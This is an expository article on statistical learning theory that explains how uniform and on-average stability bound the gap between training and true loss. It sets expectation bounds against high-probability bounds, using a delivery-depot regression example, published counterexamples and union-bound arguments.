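# Expected and High-Probability Error Bounds for Stable Learning Algorithms

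## Stability and the bound it gives on average

A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one of its training examples barely changes the model it returns. Stability limits the difference between a model's performance on its training examples and its performance on new ones. The simplest such bound takes only a few lines to prove and does not depend on the number of parameters or the form of the model. But it applies to an average over random draws of the training set, and someone who trains a model usually has just one training set. Researchers took from 2002 until August 2026 to find the best guarantee that stability can give for that one set.

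### A small regression problem

Suppose a delivery depot wants to predict what fraction of a van's battery a day's round will use. Its records hold one number per day, between 0 and 1, and nothing else, so the prediction has to be a constant. This is about the smallest regression problem there is. (If the depot also knew the length of each route, an example would be a pair of route and battery use, and the definitions below would stay the same.)

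The records are the training set $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$, and $n$ is the sample size. Assume that the days are independent draws from one distribution, which the depot does not know. A learning algorithm $A$ turns $S$ into a model $A(S)$; here it returns the average of the $n$ numbers. A loss $\ell(A(S), z)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$; here it is the squared error $(A(S) - z)^2$. Losses lie between 0 and some range $L$, and $L = 1$ in this example and wherever no other value appears. Two averages of the loss matter:

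$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\, \ell(A(S), z), \qquad \hat R(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(A(S), z_i).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random draws. $R(S)$ is the true loss, the average on fresh days from the same distribution. $\hat R(S)$ is the empirical loss or training loss, the average on the recorded days. The depot can compute $\hat R(S)$ and would like to know $R(S)$. The difference between them is the estimation error,

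$$\Delta = R(S) - \hat R(S),$$

which is positive when the model is worse than its training loss suggests. (Papers differ here: many call $\Delta$ the generalization gap, some reverse its sign, some take its absolute value.)

Suppose battery use is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 1/12. Four recorded days of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 give a prediction of 0.55, with a training loss of 0.0725 and a true loss of 0.0858, so $\Delta$ is about 0.013. Four other days of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 give a prediction of 0.5, with a training loss of 0.125 and a true loss of 0.083, so $\Delta$ is about $-0.042$. Over all possible sets of four days, $\Delta$ averages $+0.042$, because the mean of $n$ numbers is, on average, slightly closer to those numbers than to new ones. For a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the exact mean of $\Delta$ is $2\sigma^2/n$.

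Excess loss is the true loss of the trained model minus the lowest true loss available. The best constant prediction is 0.5, with a true loss of 1/12, so the prediction 0.55 has an excess loss of 0.0025. A small $\Delta$ does not guarantee a small excess loss. An algorithm that ignores the records and always predicts 0 has a mean $\Delta$ of exactly zero but an excess loss of 0.25. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) shows that mean excess loss is at most the mean of $\Delta$ plus the average amount by which the algorithm's training loss exceeds the lowest possible training loss. The depot's average minimizes the training loss (it is an empirical risk minimizer, or ERM), so that second term is zero and a limit on the mean of $\Delta$ is also a limit on mean excess loss.

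### Uniform and on-average stability

Write $S^{(i)}$ for the training set $S$ with its $i$-th example $z_i$ replaced by another example $z_i'$. An algorithm has uniform stability $\gamma$ if

$$|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z)| \le \gamma$$

for every training set $S$, every position $i$, every replacement $z_i'$ and every test point $z$. Nothing in the definition is random. For the depot, replacing one day moves the average by at most $1/n$, and that changes the squared error at any point by less than $2/n$, so $\gamma = 2/n$ will do.

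Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) introduced the condition in *Stability and Generalization* in a slightly different form, where one example is removed without being replaced. An algorithm that is stable with value $\beta$ under removal is stable with value at most $2\beta$ under replacement, because replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another. Recent papers mostly use replacement, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses removal. When papers differ by a factor of two, this difference in definition is often the reason.

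On-average stability limits the effect of a replacement only on average over random data. In the version of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues the condition is

$$\left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[ \ell(A(S), z_i') - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i') \big] \right| \le \gamma,$$

where $S$ and the replacements $z_i'$ are independent draws from the data distribution. The test point is the replacement itself, which belongs to $S^{(i)}$ and not to $S$. The absolute value stands outside the average, so increases and decreases in loss can cancel. Other versions put it inside, or measure the change in the model's parameters instead of its loss. *Generalization and Optimization of SGD with Lookahead* (2025) uses a parameter version: if the parameters move by $\epsilon$ on average and the loss has slope at most $G$, the mean estimation error is at most $G\epsilon$.

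The depot example shows how far apart the two conditions can be. Suppose we add a rule that the prediction is 0 whenever any record is exactly 0. Under a continuous distribution, an exact 0 has probability zero, so on-average stability is unchanged. But the uniform stability parameter becomes $\gamma = 1$, because replacing one record with 0 in a training set of all ones changes the prediction from 1 to 0. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, uniform stability converts so readily into guarantees because it is a worst-case condition, and for the same reason it can be too strong a requirement for large nonconvex models.

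In classification with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, changing one training example either changes a deterministic classifier's loss at a point by 1 or leaves it the same. Its uniform stability is therefore 0 or 1, and 0 means that the loss doesn't depend on the training data. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoided this problem by using a smoothed loss computed from a real-valued score. Another way is to randomize the classifier and average its loss.

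### What is random

The training set $S$ is random, so $A(S)$, the true loss, the training loss and $\Delta$ are random too. The distribution is fixed but unknown. The true loss is already an average over fresh examples, so they add no further randomness.

Many algorithms also make random choices of their own. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, improves a model in small steps and picks the examples for each step at random. Bousquet and Elisseeff considered only deterministic algorithms. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, extended the definition to randomized algorithms by requiring that, for every test point, the loss averaged over the algorithm's random choices differ by at most $\gamma$ between the two training sets. The resulting guarantee is an average over both these random choices and the training set.

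Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, point out that applying a theorem for deterministic algorithms to the loss averaged over a randomized algorithm's coin flips bounds only the average estimation error over those flips. The error of the particular run that someone keeps may differ from this average. To bound it, one has to show that the algorithm is stable for nearly all outcomes of its coin flips.

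### The swapping argument

The bound on the mean of $\Delta$ relies on a symmetry. A training example and a fresh example are independent draws from the same distribution, so they are interchangeable until the algorithm trains on one of them.

Start with the training loss. Its mean is the average over $i$ of $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S), z_i)$, the loss at an example that took part in training. Draw a fresh example $z_i'$ and put it in the place of $z_i$. The new training set $S^{(i)}$ together with $z_i'$ has the same joint distribution as $S$ together with $z_i$: in both cases there are $n$ independent draws and the test point is the $i$-th of them. So

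$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S), z_i) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i').$$

Now the true loss. The example $z_i'$ had no part in training $A(S)$, so it serves as a fresh test point for that model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(S) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S), z_i').$$

Subtract, and average over the $n$ positions:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S), z_i') - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i')\big].$$

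Each bracket compares the losses of two models at the same point, and the training sets of the two models differ in one example. Uniform stability limits every bracket to between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, whatever the draws were. An average of such numbers lies in the same interval, hence

$$|\mathbb{E}\,\Delta| \le \gamma.$$

The swap is necessary because without it we would be comparing one model's losses at two different points, $z_i$ and $z_i'$, and stability does not bound the difference between them.

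Every step of the argument before the last is an equality, so on-average stability in the form given above is equivalent to a small mean estimation error, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state. A proof that $\Delta$ is small on average therefore also proves on-average stability, with the same constant. Uniform stability serves only as a convenient way to check the condition without knowing the distribution. Conditions of intermediate strength also exist. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from the same identity, replaces each signed change by its absolute value, and then takes the worst replacement and test point; each step gives a valid but weaker bound. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) lets the stability value depend on the training set, and the mean estimation error is then at most the average of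 that value.

For the depot, the bound is $2/n$ and the exact mean under the uniform distribution is $1/(6n)$, twelve times smaller. Some gap is natural because $\gamma$ has to cover the most extreme records and the mean does not. But no better general bound exists. For example, with a continuous distribution, an algorithm could have a loss of 1/2 everywhere except at its own training examples, where the loss is $1/2 - \gamma$. Replacing an example then changes the loss at any point by at most $\gamma$, and $\Delta$ equals $\gamma$ for every training set without repeated examples. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, calls the bound on the mean simple and sharp.

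### Means, second moments and tails

An expectation bound limits the mean of $\Delta$. It does not limit its spread, because positive and negative errors cancel in the mean. Markov's inequality, the usual tool for getting from a mean to a probability, does not apply here because it requires a quantity that is never negative, and $\Delta$ can be negative.

A second-moment bound limits the mean of $\Delta^2$, where nothing cancels. For losses between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff's work gives $\mathbb{E}\,\Delta^2 \le 1/(2n) + 6\gamma$, and Feldman and Vondrák improved this to $16\gamma^2 + 2/n$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.01$ the square root of the bound falls from about 0.25 to about 0.04, still four times the limit on the mean. Chebyshev's inequality turns a second moment into a probability: except with probability $\delta$,

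$$|\Delta| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\Delta^2/\delta}.$$

The factor $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ is 10 at $\delta = 0.01$ and 1,000 at one in a million.

A high-probability bound, or tail bound, also holds except with probability $\delta$, but the limit grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. The failure probability $\delta$ is the highest allowed probability of drawing a training set for which the limit is wrong. It does not refer to the next day's prediction. If a thousand depots each kept their own records and used a bound with $\delta = 0.01$, we would expect at most ten to fall outside the limit, and those depots could not tell this from their own records.

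The benchmark for all such bounds is a model that someone fixed before the data arrived. Its losses on the $n$ examples are then independent numbers between 0 and $L$, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average strays from the true loss:

$$\Pr\big(|\Delta| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2 e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/L^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

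$$|\Delta| \le L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{except with probability } \delta.$$

This is the sampling error, which is about 0.016 for $n = 10{,}000$, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The table compares it with the limit from Chebyshev's inequality for the same fixed model, whose average loss has variance at most $1/(4n)$.

| Failure probability δ | Chebyshev | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
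| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.022 |
| 0.000001 | 5.0 (no information) | 0.027 |

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to a trained model's losses on its own training set, because the model depends on all $n$ examples and so the losses are no longer independent. Even so, no general guarantee can be smaller than the sampling error. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, observe that an algorithm that always returns the same function has $\gamma = 0$ but still incurs this error. At $n = 10{,}000$ the depot's bound on the mean is 0.0002, about eighty times smaller than the sampling error at $\delta = 0.01$. A tail bound must therefore account for both the chance variation that even a fixed model has and any error added by the model's dependence on the training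 set.

These two parts can have different shapes. A tail is sub-Gaussian if the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls at least as fast as under a bell curve, like $e^{-t^2}$. The limit then grows like $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, as in Hoeffding's inequality. In a sub-exponential tail the probability falls only like $e^{-t}$, and the limit grows like $\log(1/\delta)$. For example, if errors above some threshold have probability 0.01, errors above twice that threshold have a probability of about one in a hundred million with a bell-curve tail and one in ten thousand with an exponential tail.

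In *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) restate sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential tail bounds as moment bounds, which are often easier to handle in proofs. The $p$-th moment norm $(\mathbb{E}|\Delta|^p)^{1/p}$ grows like $\sqrt{p}$ for a sub-Gaussian tail and like $p$ for a sub-exponential one. Each kind of bound implies the other up to constants.

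Both shapes appear in the bound that Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved for every uniformly stable algorithm. Up to a constant factor, and except with probability $\delta$,

$$|\Delta| \lesssim \gamma \log\frac{1}{\delta} + L\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left term is the stability term, which is sub-exponential, and the right term is the sampling error. Dewasurendra showed in the same month that some uniformly stable algorithms have errors this large, so the formula is the best possible up to constants. Leaving constants aside, the stability term is larger once $\log(1/\delta)$ exceeds $L^2/(\gamma^2 n)$. For the depot at $n = 10{,}000$ that threshold is 2,500, and reaching it would take a far smaller failure probability than anyone would ask for. With $\gamma = 0.01$ the threshold is 1, so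 the stability term matters even when $\delta$ is not small.

### From nearest neighbours to uniform stability

According to Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, the idea of changing one example goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who used it in 1974 to prove an expectation bound for an early form of the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. The line of work that led to uniform stability began with nearest-neighbour rules, which label a new point using the $k$ closest training points.

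Training loss is a poor estimate of true loss for such rules. With $k = 1$ and continuous data, every training point is its own nearest neighbour, so the training loss is 0 whatever the true loss is. In the swapping argument, putting a fresh example into the training set rarely affects the label of another random point, but it reduces the loss on the example itself to 0, so the mean of $\Delta$ equals the mean true loss. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, therefore used the leave-one-out estimate, which is the fraction of training examples that the rule misclassifies when it uses only the other examples. They proved that the mean squared difference between this estimate and the true error rate is at most $A/n$, where $A$ depends only on $k$ and the number of classes. This second-moment bound holds for every distribution.

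Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, obtained the first exponential tails for these rules. The probability that the leave-one-out estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/18} + 6e^{-n\varepsilon^3/(108k(c_d+2))},$$

where $c_d$ is the largest number of points in $d$ dimensions that can share one nearest neighbour (2 on a line, 6 in the plane). An exponential bound is not automatically the more useful one. For the single nearest neighbour in the plane, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this formula requires about 5.5 million examples. Rogers and Wagner's second moment, which Devroye and Wagner quote as $(0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n^2$, requires about 62,500 with Chebyshev's inequality. The exponential bound becomes the better of the two only when $\delta$ drops somewhat below one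 in ten thousand.

Those proofs relied on the geometry of neighbours. Bousquet and Elisseeff replaced the geometry with a condition that one can state for any algorithm, uniform stability, and they covered the training loss as well as the leave-one-out estimate. They sorted the existing notions by strength, with uniform stability at the top, and for the weaker notions they obtained bounds that grow like $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. For uniform stability they used the bounded-differences inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for general functions of independent inputs, and obtained a sub-Gaussian tail bound of order

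$$\left(\gamma\sqrt{n} + \frac{L}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

When $\gamma$ is of order $1/n$, as it is for the depot, this expression matches the sampling error up to a constant. When $\gamma$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the expression does not shrink as the training set grows, although the bound on the mean still does.

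## How a small average error can hide large errors in single runs

The mean of $\Delta$ can be small even when every run has a large error, because positive and negative errors can cancel. It can also be small when the error is tiny in nearly all runs and huge in a few. Averaging $|\Delta|$ instead prevents cancellation but can still hide these rare failures.

### A fair coin and a memorized training set

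Suppose each example is an input with a label of 0 or 1, and the inputs come from a continuous distribution, so they never repeat. The loss is the absolute error, $|\text{prediction} - \text{label}|$. The algorithm memorizes the training set and flips a fair coin. The model then predicts the right label at every training input if the coin lands heads, and the wrong label if it lands tails. It predicts 1/2 at all other inputs.

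A fresh input is almost surely one that the model has not seen, and there the loss is 1/2 whichever label is right. So the true loss is 1/2 in every run:

| Coin | Training loss | True loss | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| Tails | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The values in the table do not depend on the sample size, so more data does not help. The mean of $\Delta$ is exactly 0, which is better than the depot's, but the training loss is off by 1/2 in every run. The model need not be bad. If the labels are fair coin flips, no model has a true loss below 1/2, and the excess loss is 0 in every run. In that case, the error harms only someone who uses the training loss to estimate the true loss.

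Under the usual definition for randomized algorithms, which averages the loss over the coin flip, this algorithm is perfectly stable, with $\gamma = 0$, like an algorithm that ignores its data. At a training input, the two possible predictions are 0 and 1, so the average loss is 1/2 for either label. The average loss is also 1/2 at every other input, so it does not depend on the training set. If the coin is fixed at heads, however, changing the label of one training example changes the loss at the original example from 0 to 1, so $\gamma = 1$.

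The estimation error averaged over the coin is 0 for every training set, so even a perfect tail bound on that average would give no information about the error in the single run that someone keeps.

### One bit of the data in place of the coin

The example also works with a deterministic algorithm. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the algorithm counts how many training inputs exceed 1/2. The model gives the right labels on the training set if the count is even and the wrong ones if it is odd. Even and odd counts are equally likely, so the table does not change.

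It is still stable on average. In the swapping argument, each term compares two losses at a replacement example $z_i'$:

$$\ell(A(S), z_i') - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i').$$

The model $A(S)$ was trained without $z_i'$, so the left-hand loss is 1/2. The model $A(S^{(i)})$ has memorized $z_i'$, so the right-hand loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every difference is $+1/2$ or $-1/2$ and the mean is 0, so the on-average stability parameter is 0. If we put the absolute value inside the average, the parameter is 1/2.

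The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) interprets average stability in two ways, as the algorithm's average sensitivity to a change in one example and as the average difference between losses on seen and unseen examples. Only the second interpretation is reliable here, because the algorithm is very sensitive to each example but the resulting changes have opposite signs and cancel in the average.

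The algorithm is no longer uniformly stable when the bit replaces the coin. Replacing an input below 1/2 with one above 1/2 turns an even count into an odd one, and the loss at all the other $n-1$ training examples rises from 0 to 1. So $\gamma = 1$, the largest possible value. Feldman and Vondrák's bound on the mean of $\Delta^2$ shows that a deterministic algorithm with a small $\gamma$ cannot behave like this on large training sets.

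### Two published counterexamples

The coin-flip example simplifies a construction from *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning* (Alabdulmohsin, 2016). In that construction, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the model guesses at random on unseen inputs instead of predicting 1/2. The mean of $\Delta$ is 0 for every sample size, but $|\Delta|$ equals 1/2 with probability 1.

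The zero mean also depends on how we score the model. Suppose we reverse all of the model's answers after tails and leave them alone after heads. The training loss is then 0 in every run, the true loss is still 1/2, and the mean of $\Delta$ rises from 0 to 1/2. Alabdulmohsin notes that a single bit of information is enough to remove the apparent advantage.

A small average error can hide large errors in single runs even when the model carries no information about any single training example. Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022) built such a case in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*. The examples are binary strings of length $d$, all equally likely, and the training set size $n$ is a power of two. A model is a division of all $2^d$ strings into blocks of $n$ strings each. Given a training set without repeats, the algorithm picks at random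 one of the divisions in which the training set forms a block. Repeats are very rare when $d$ is large. The loss at a string is 0 if the strings in its block contain an even number of ones in total, and 1 if odd.

All training examples lie in the same block, so the training loss is 0 or 1. About half of all blocks are odd, so the true loss is close to 1/2. The training block cannot be identified from the model alone, and every string remains equally likely to have been, say, the third example. The model is therefore statistically independent of any single training example. The mean of $\Delta$ is 0, but $|\Delta|$ is at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/2.

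Some bounds limit the mean of $\Delta$ through the mutual information between the model and single examples, a measure of dependence that is 0 for independent quantities. Those bounds are correct here, since the mean is 0. But this case shows that no bound of this type can exist for the mean of $\Delta^2$ or for the probability of a large error.

The reason becomes visible when we expand the square. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss at the $i$-th training example:

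$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,k} \mathbb{E}\big[(R(S) - \ell_i)(R(S) - \ell_k)\big].$$

The mean of $\Delta$ involves the training examples one at a time, but the mean of $\Delta^2$ involves pairs. For a fixed model, the terms with $i \neq k$ are 0 because the examples are independent, and the other $n$ terms contribute at most $1/(4n)$. In the coin-flip example all $n^2$ terms equal 1/4, because all the training losses err in the same direction at once. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove a bound to match. For losses between 0 and 1,

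$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta^2 \le \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \ne k}\sqrt{2\, I(A(S); z_i, z_k)},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the model and a pair of training examples. In their construction this information is large, because anyone who has the model and one training example can read off the whole training set.

The construction also conflicts with a positive result in Alabdulmohsin's paper, which says that

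$$\Pr(|\Delta| \ge t) \le \frac{5}{2t}\left(J + \sqrt{\frac{\log 9}{25 n}}\right),$$

where $J$ measures the dependence between the model and one randomly chosen training example. In the block construction $J = 0$. With $n = 1{,}024$ and $t = 1/4$ the right-hand side is about 0.1, but the probability is at least 1/2, so the inequality cannot hold in this form. Its proof relies on the claim that a few extra bits about the training set can add only a little dependence on single examples. In the block construction one extra bit, whether the training block is even or odd, rules out about half of all strings. A weaker form of the inequality takes $J$ at its worst over all data distributions. The example does not refute that form, because under other distributions the same algorithm's output does depend on single examples.

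How often errors cancel outside such constructions depends on the model. Harutyunyan and colleagues remark that the training loss rarely exceeds the true loss in practice. If $\Delta$ is never negative, the mean of $|\Delta|$ equals the mean of $\Delta$ and nothing cancels. That is plausible for large models that nearly memorize their data, but not for simple ones. With 10,000 days of uniformly distributed battery use, the depot's $\Delta$ is negative for nearly half of all training sets, and its standard deviation is about 0.00075, some 45 times its mean. The hidden spread here is ordinary sampling error, which is harmless at this size.

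### When Markov's inequality applies

Markov's inequality turns a mean into a probability. If $X$ is never negative, then for every $t > 0$

$$\Pr(X \ge t) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}X}{t}.$$

To prove it, replace $X$ by $t$ wherever $X \ge t$ and by 0 everywhere else. Neither replacement increases $X$, and the new quantity has mean $t \cdot \Pr(X \ge t)$.

The replacement by 0 fails for a signed error because replacing $-1/2$ by 0 raises the value. If we applied the inequality to the coin-flip example anyway, it would give $\Delta \ge 1/2$ a probability of 0, when the actual probability is 1/2. Feldman and Vondrák point out that, for this reason, the bound $|\mathbb{E}\,\Delta| \le \gamma$ does not imply even the weak guarantee that $\Delta$ is at most of order $\gamma/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

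Excess loss is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it. *A Note on High-Probability versus In-Expectation Guarantees of Generalization Bounds* (Mey, 2020) explains that if the mean excess loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the excess loss is at most $\varepsilon/\delta$ except with probability $\delta$. Training several times can replace the factor $1/\delta$ with a logarithm, but this requires more data. Conversely, when losses lie between 0 and 1, an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ except with probability $\delta$ has a mean of at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. Researchers usually have to derive the two kinds of guarantee separately to get the best version of each. Mey gives the example of the support vector machine for perfectly separable data. Vapnik and Chapelle showed in 2000 that its expected error falls like $1/n$, but a high-probability bound with the same rate followed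 only in 2020.

Excess loss can be negative when it is measured against the best model in a reference class but the algorithm may return a model from outside that class, a setup used in many papers. Such an algorithm can beat every model in the class, and its negative excess losses can then cancel positive ones in the average, as happens with $\Delta$. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (Van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2023) describes an example found by Audibert. The exponential weights algorithm averages the predictions of a finite set of models, giving more weight to those with lower past losses. Under squared loss, its mean excess loss is of order $1/n$, but no high-probability bound better than order $1/\sqrt{n}$ holds. A published high-probability guarantee for a logistic regression method was derived from the mean, and other researchers later noticed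 that this step was invalid because the method could return models outside the reference class. Van der Hoeven and colleagues give a modified method for which a guarantee of that kind does hold.

Markov's inequality also applies to $|\Delta|$, provided that one can bound its mean. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did this for empirical risk minimizers. Let $h$ be a fixed model with the lowest true loss in the class, and write $R_h$ and $\hat R_h$ for its true and training loss. An ERM's training loss is at most $\hat R_h$, and its true loss is at least $R_h$. Hence

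$$-\Delta = \hat R(S) - R(S) \le \hat R_h - R_h.$$

The right-hand side is the sampling error of a model that does not depend on the data, and its mean absolute value is at most $L/(2\sqrt{n})$. So an ERM's training loss can exceed its true loss only by as much as chance allows for one fixed model. Since $|\Delta|$ equals $\Delta$ plus twice its negative part,

$$\mathbb{E}|\Delta| \le \gamma + \frac{L}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

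On-average stability is enough for this bound, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write as $\gamma + 2B/\sqrt{n}$ for losses between $-B$ and $B$. If the algorithm only comes close to the lowest training loss, the bound grows by twice the average shortfall. When the coin lands tails, the coin-flip algorithm has a training loss of 1, although 0 was possible. Its average shortfall is 1/2, so the bound grows by 1, which rightly makes it useless for this algorithm.

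For the depot with 10,000 days, the mean of $|\Delta|$ is at most 0.0102. Markov's inequality then gives $|\Delta| \le 0.204$ with probability at least 0.95. For a failure probability of $\delta = 0.01$, the bound rises to 1.02, which is uninformative because the losses cannot exceed 1. For a fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.016 at the same $\delta$.

### Rare large failures

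Once the mean of $|\Delta|$ is known to be small, cancellation is no longer a concern, but a few runs can still go badly wrong. How many depends on what exactly is small. Suppose the typical error is 0.01, and we ask how likely an error of 0.1 or more is:

| Quantity equal to 0.01 | Inequality | Highest probability of an error of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Markov | 0.1 |
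| Root mean square error | Chebyshev | 0.01 |
| Scale σ of a sub-Gaussian tail | $2e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ | about $4 \times 10^{-22}$ |

In a thousand runs, we should be prepared for a hundred such errors under the assumption in the top row, ten under the one in the middle row, and none under the one in the last row. The Markov and Chebyshev limits are exact for some distributions. For example, an error that is 0.1 in one run out of ten and 0 in the others has a mean of 0.01, which meets the Markov limit. An error that is 0.1 in one run out of a hundred and 0 in the others has a root mean square of 0.01, which meets the Chebyshev limit.

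Chebyshev's inequality is Markov's inequality applied to $\Delta^2$, and applying Markov's inequality to higher powers of $|\Delta|$ can give a smaller bound. If the fourth moment is three times $0.01^4$, as for a bell curve, the probability that $|\Delta|$ is at least 0.1 is at most 0.0003. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen obtain their tail bound this way, using the power $q = \log(e^2/\delta)$, which rises with the confidence required. By Markov's inequality, $|\Delta|$ exceeds $e$ times its $q$-th moment norm, $(\mathbb{E}|\Delta|^q)^{1/q}$, with probability at most $e^{-q}$, which is less than $\delta$. The tail bound therefore requires a bound on this norm, which is the hard part because $q$ can be large.

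Some learning algorithms are stable on average but still have rare large failures. In an example by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each training example has an input and two independent random signs, $y$ and $z$. The class contains two good models, which have a true loss of 0 and whose training loss depends on the sum of the signs $y$. It also contains many bad models with a true loss of 1, each of which does well only on finitely many inputs. One of the good models has the lowest training loss unless the signs $y$ add up to 0. If they do, a bad model fitted to the training inputs nearly always has a slightly lower training loss than the good models. For even $n$ this happens with a probability of about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, or one run in 125 at $n = 10{,}000$. The mean excess loss is thus about 0.008, although the excess loss in any single run is either 0 or 1. Replacing one example matters only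 if the signs $y$ add up to 0 before or after the replacement, so this ERM is stable on average, with a parameter of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The one-inclusion graph algorithm, a well-known classification algorithm, has the same weakness. If some classifier in the class fits all the labels, the algorithm's mean error rate is at most $d/(n+1)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. No algorithm does substantially better on average. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the algorithm also achieves the optimal high-probability bound, of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/n$. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) refuted this in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*. They showed that, for most classes of practical interest and a wide range of $\delta$, some versions of the algorithm have no better high-probability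 bound than the one from Markov's inequality, which is of order $d/(n\delta)$.

The simplest case in Aden-Ali and colleagues' work uses classifiers that assign the label 1 to at most one point, with $2n$ equally likely inputs and a true label of 0 everywhere. The algorithm has some freedom in choosing its predictions, and the bound on the mean limits only the total number of wrong ones. Scattering the wrong predictions at random spreads them over the training sets, and the error rate then almost never exceeds the order of $\log(n)/n$. Aden-Ali and colleagues instead used an error-correcting code to concentrate them on about one training set in $2n$, where the model is wrong half of the time. At $n = 10{,}000$, that is about one training set in 20,000, which adds only about 0.000025 to the mean error rate.

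For some classes, other versions of the same algorithm do attain the optimal high-probability bound. The same proof gives the same bound on the mean for both the good and the bad versions, so we cannot use it to tell them apart.

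## Repeated use, tuning and early stopping

A bound on the average error is enough when only the total loss over many independent runs matters, because good and bad runs offset each other. A stronger bound is needed when one bad run does harm, or when someone picks a run because its loss looks good. Feldman and Vondrák list the usual cases where an average bound is not enough. A learning algorithm may run many times, alone or as a subroutine of another algorithm. Users try several values of the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the step size) and keep the ones with the lowest empirical error. Many optimizers also stop when the empirical error meets some condition.

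### Many runs and the union bound

Suppose a company has 1,000 depots, each of which trains a model on its own records, and wants one limit that holds for all of them. Let $k$ be the number of runs, and let $\Delta_j$ be the estimation error of run $j$. If each run exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta'$, then

$$\Pr\big(|\Delta_j| > \varepsilon \text{ for some } j\big) \le \sum_{j=1}^k \Pr\big(|\Delta_j| > \varepsilon\big) \le k\delta'.$$

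By the union bound, the overall failure probability across $k$ runs is at most $\delta$ if each run's error limit fails with probability at most $\delta/k$. The runs do not have to be independent, so this also holds for $k$ runs on the same training set.

The cost depends on how fast the limit grows as the failure probability shrinks. The table uses $\delta = 0.01$ for all runs together.

| What we know about each error | Limit for 1 run | Limit for 1,000 runs | Growth |
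|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian tail $2e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ | 3.3σ | 4.9σ | 1.5 times |
| Exponential tail $e^{-t/s}$ | 4.6s | 11.5s | 2.5 times |
| Root mean square σ (Chebyshev) | 10σ | 316σ | 32 times |
| Mean absolute error m (Markov) | 100m | 100,000m | 1,000 times |

Going from one run to $k$ runs adds a multiple of $\ln k$ to the limit if the tail is exponential, but multiplies the limit by $k$ if we use Markov's inequality. To cover $k$ runs with the best possible bound for uniformly stable algorithms, $\gamma\log(1/\delta) + L\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, we only have to replace $\delta$ with $\delta/k$. For $\gamma = 0.01$ and $n = 10{,}000$, leaving constants aside, the sum rises from about 0.07 for one run to about 0.15 for a thousand.

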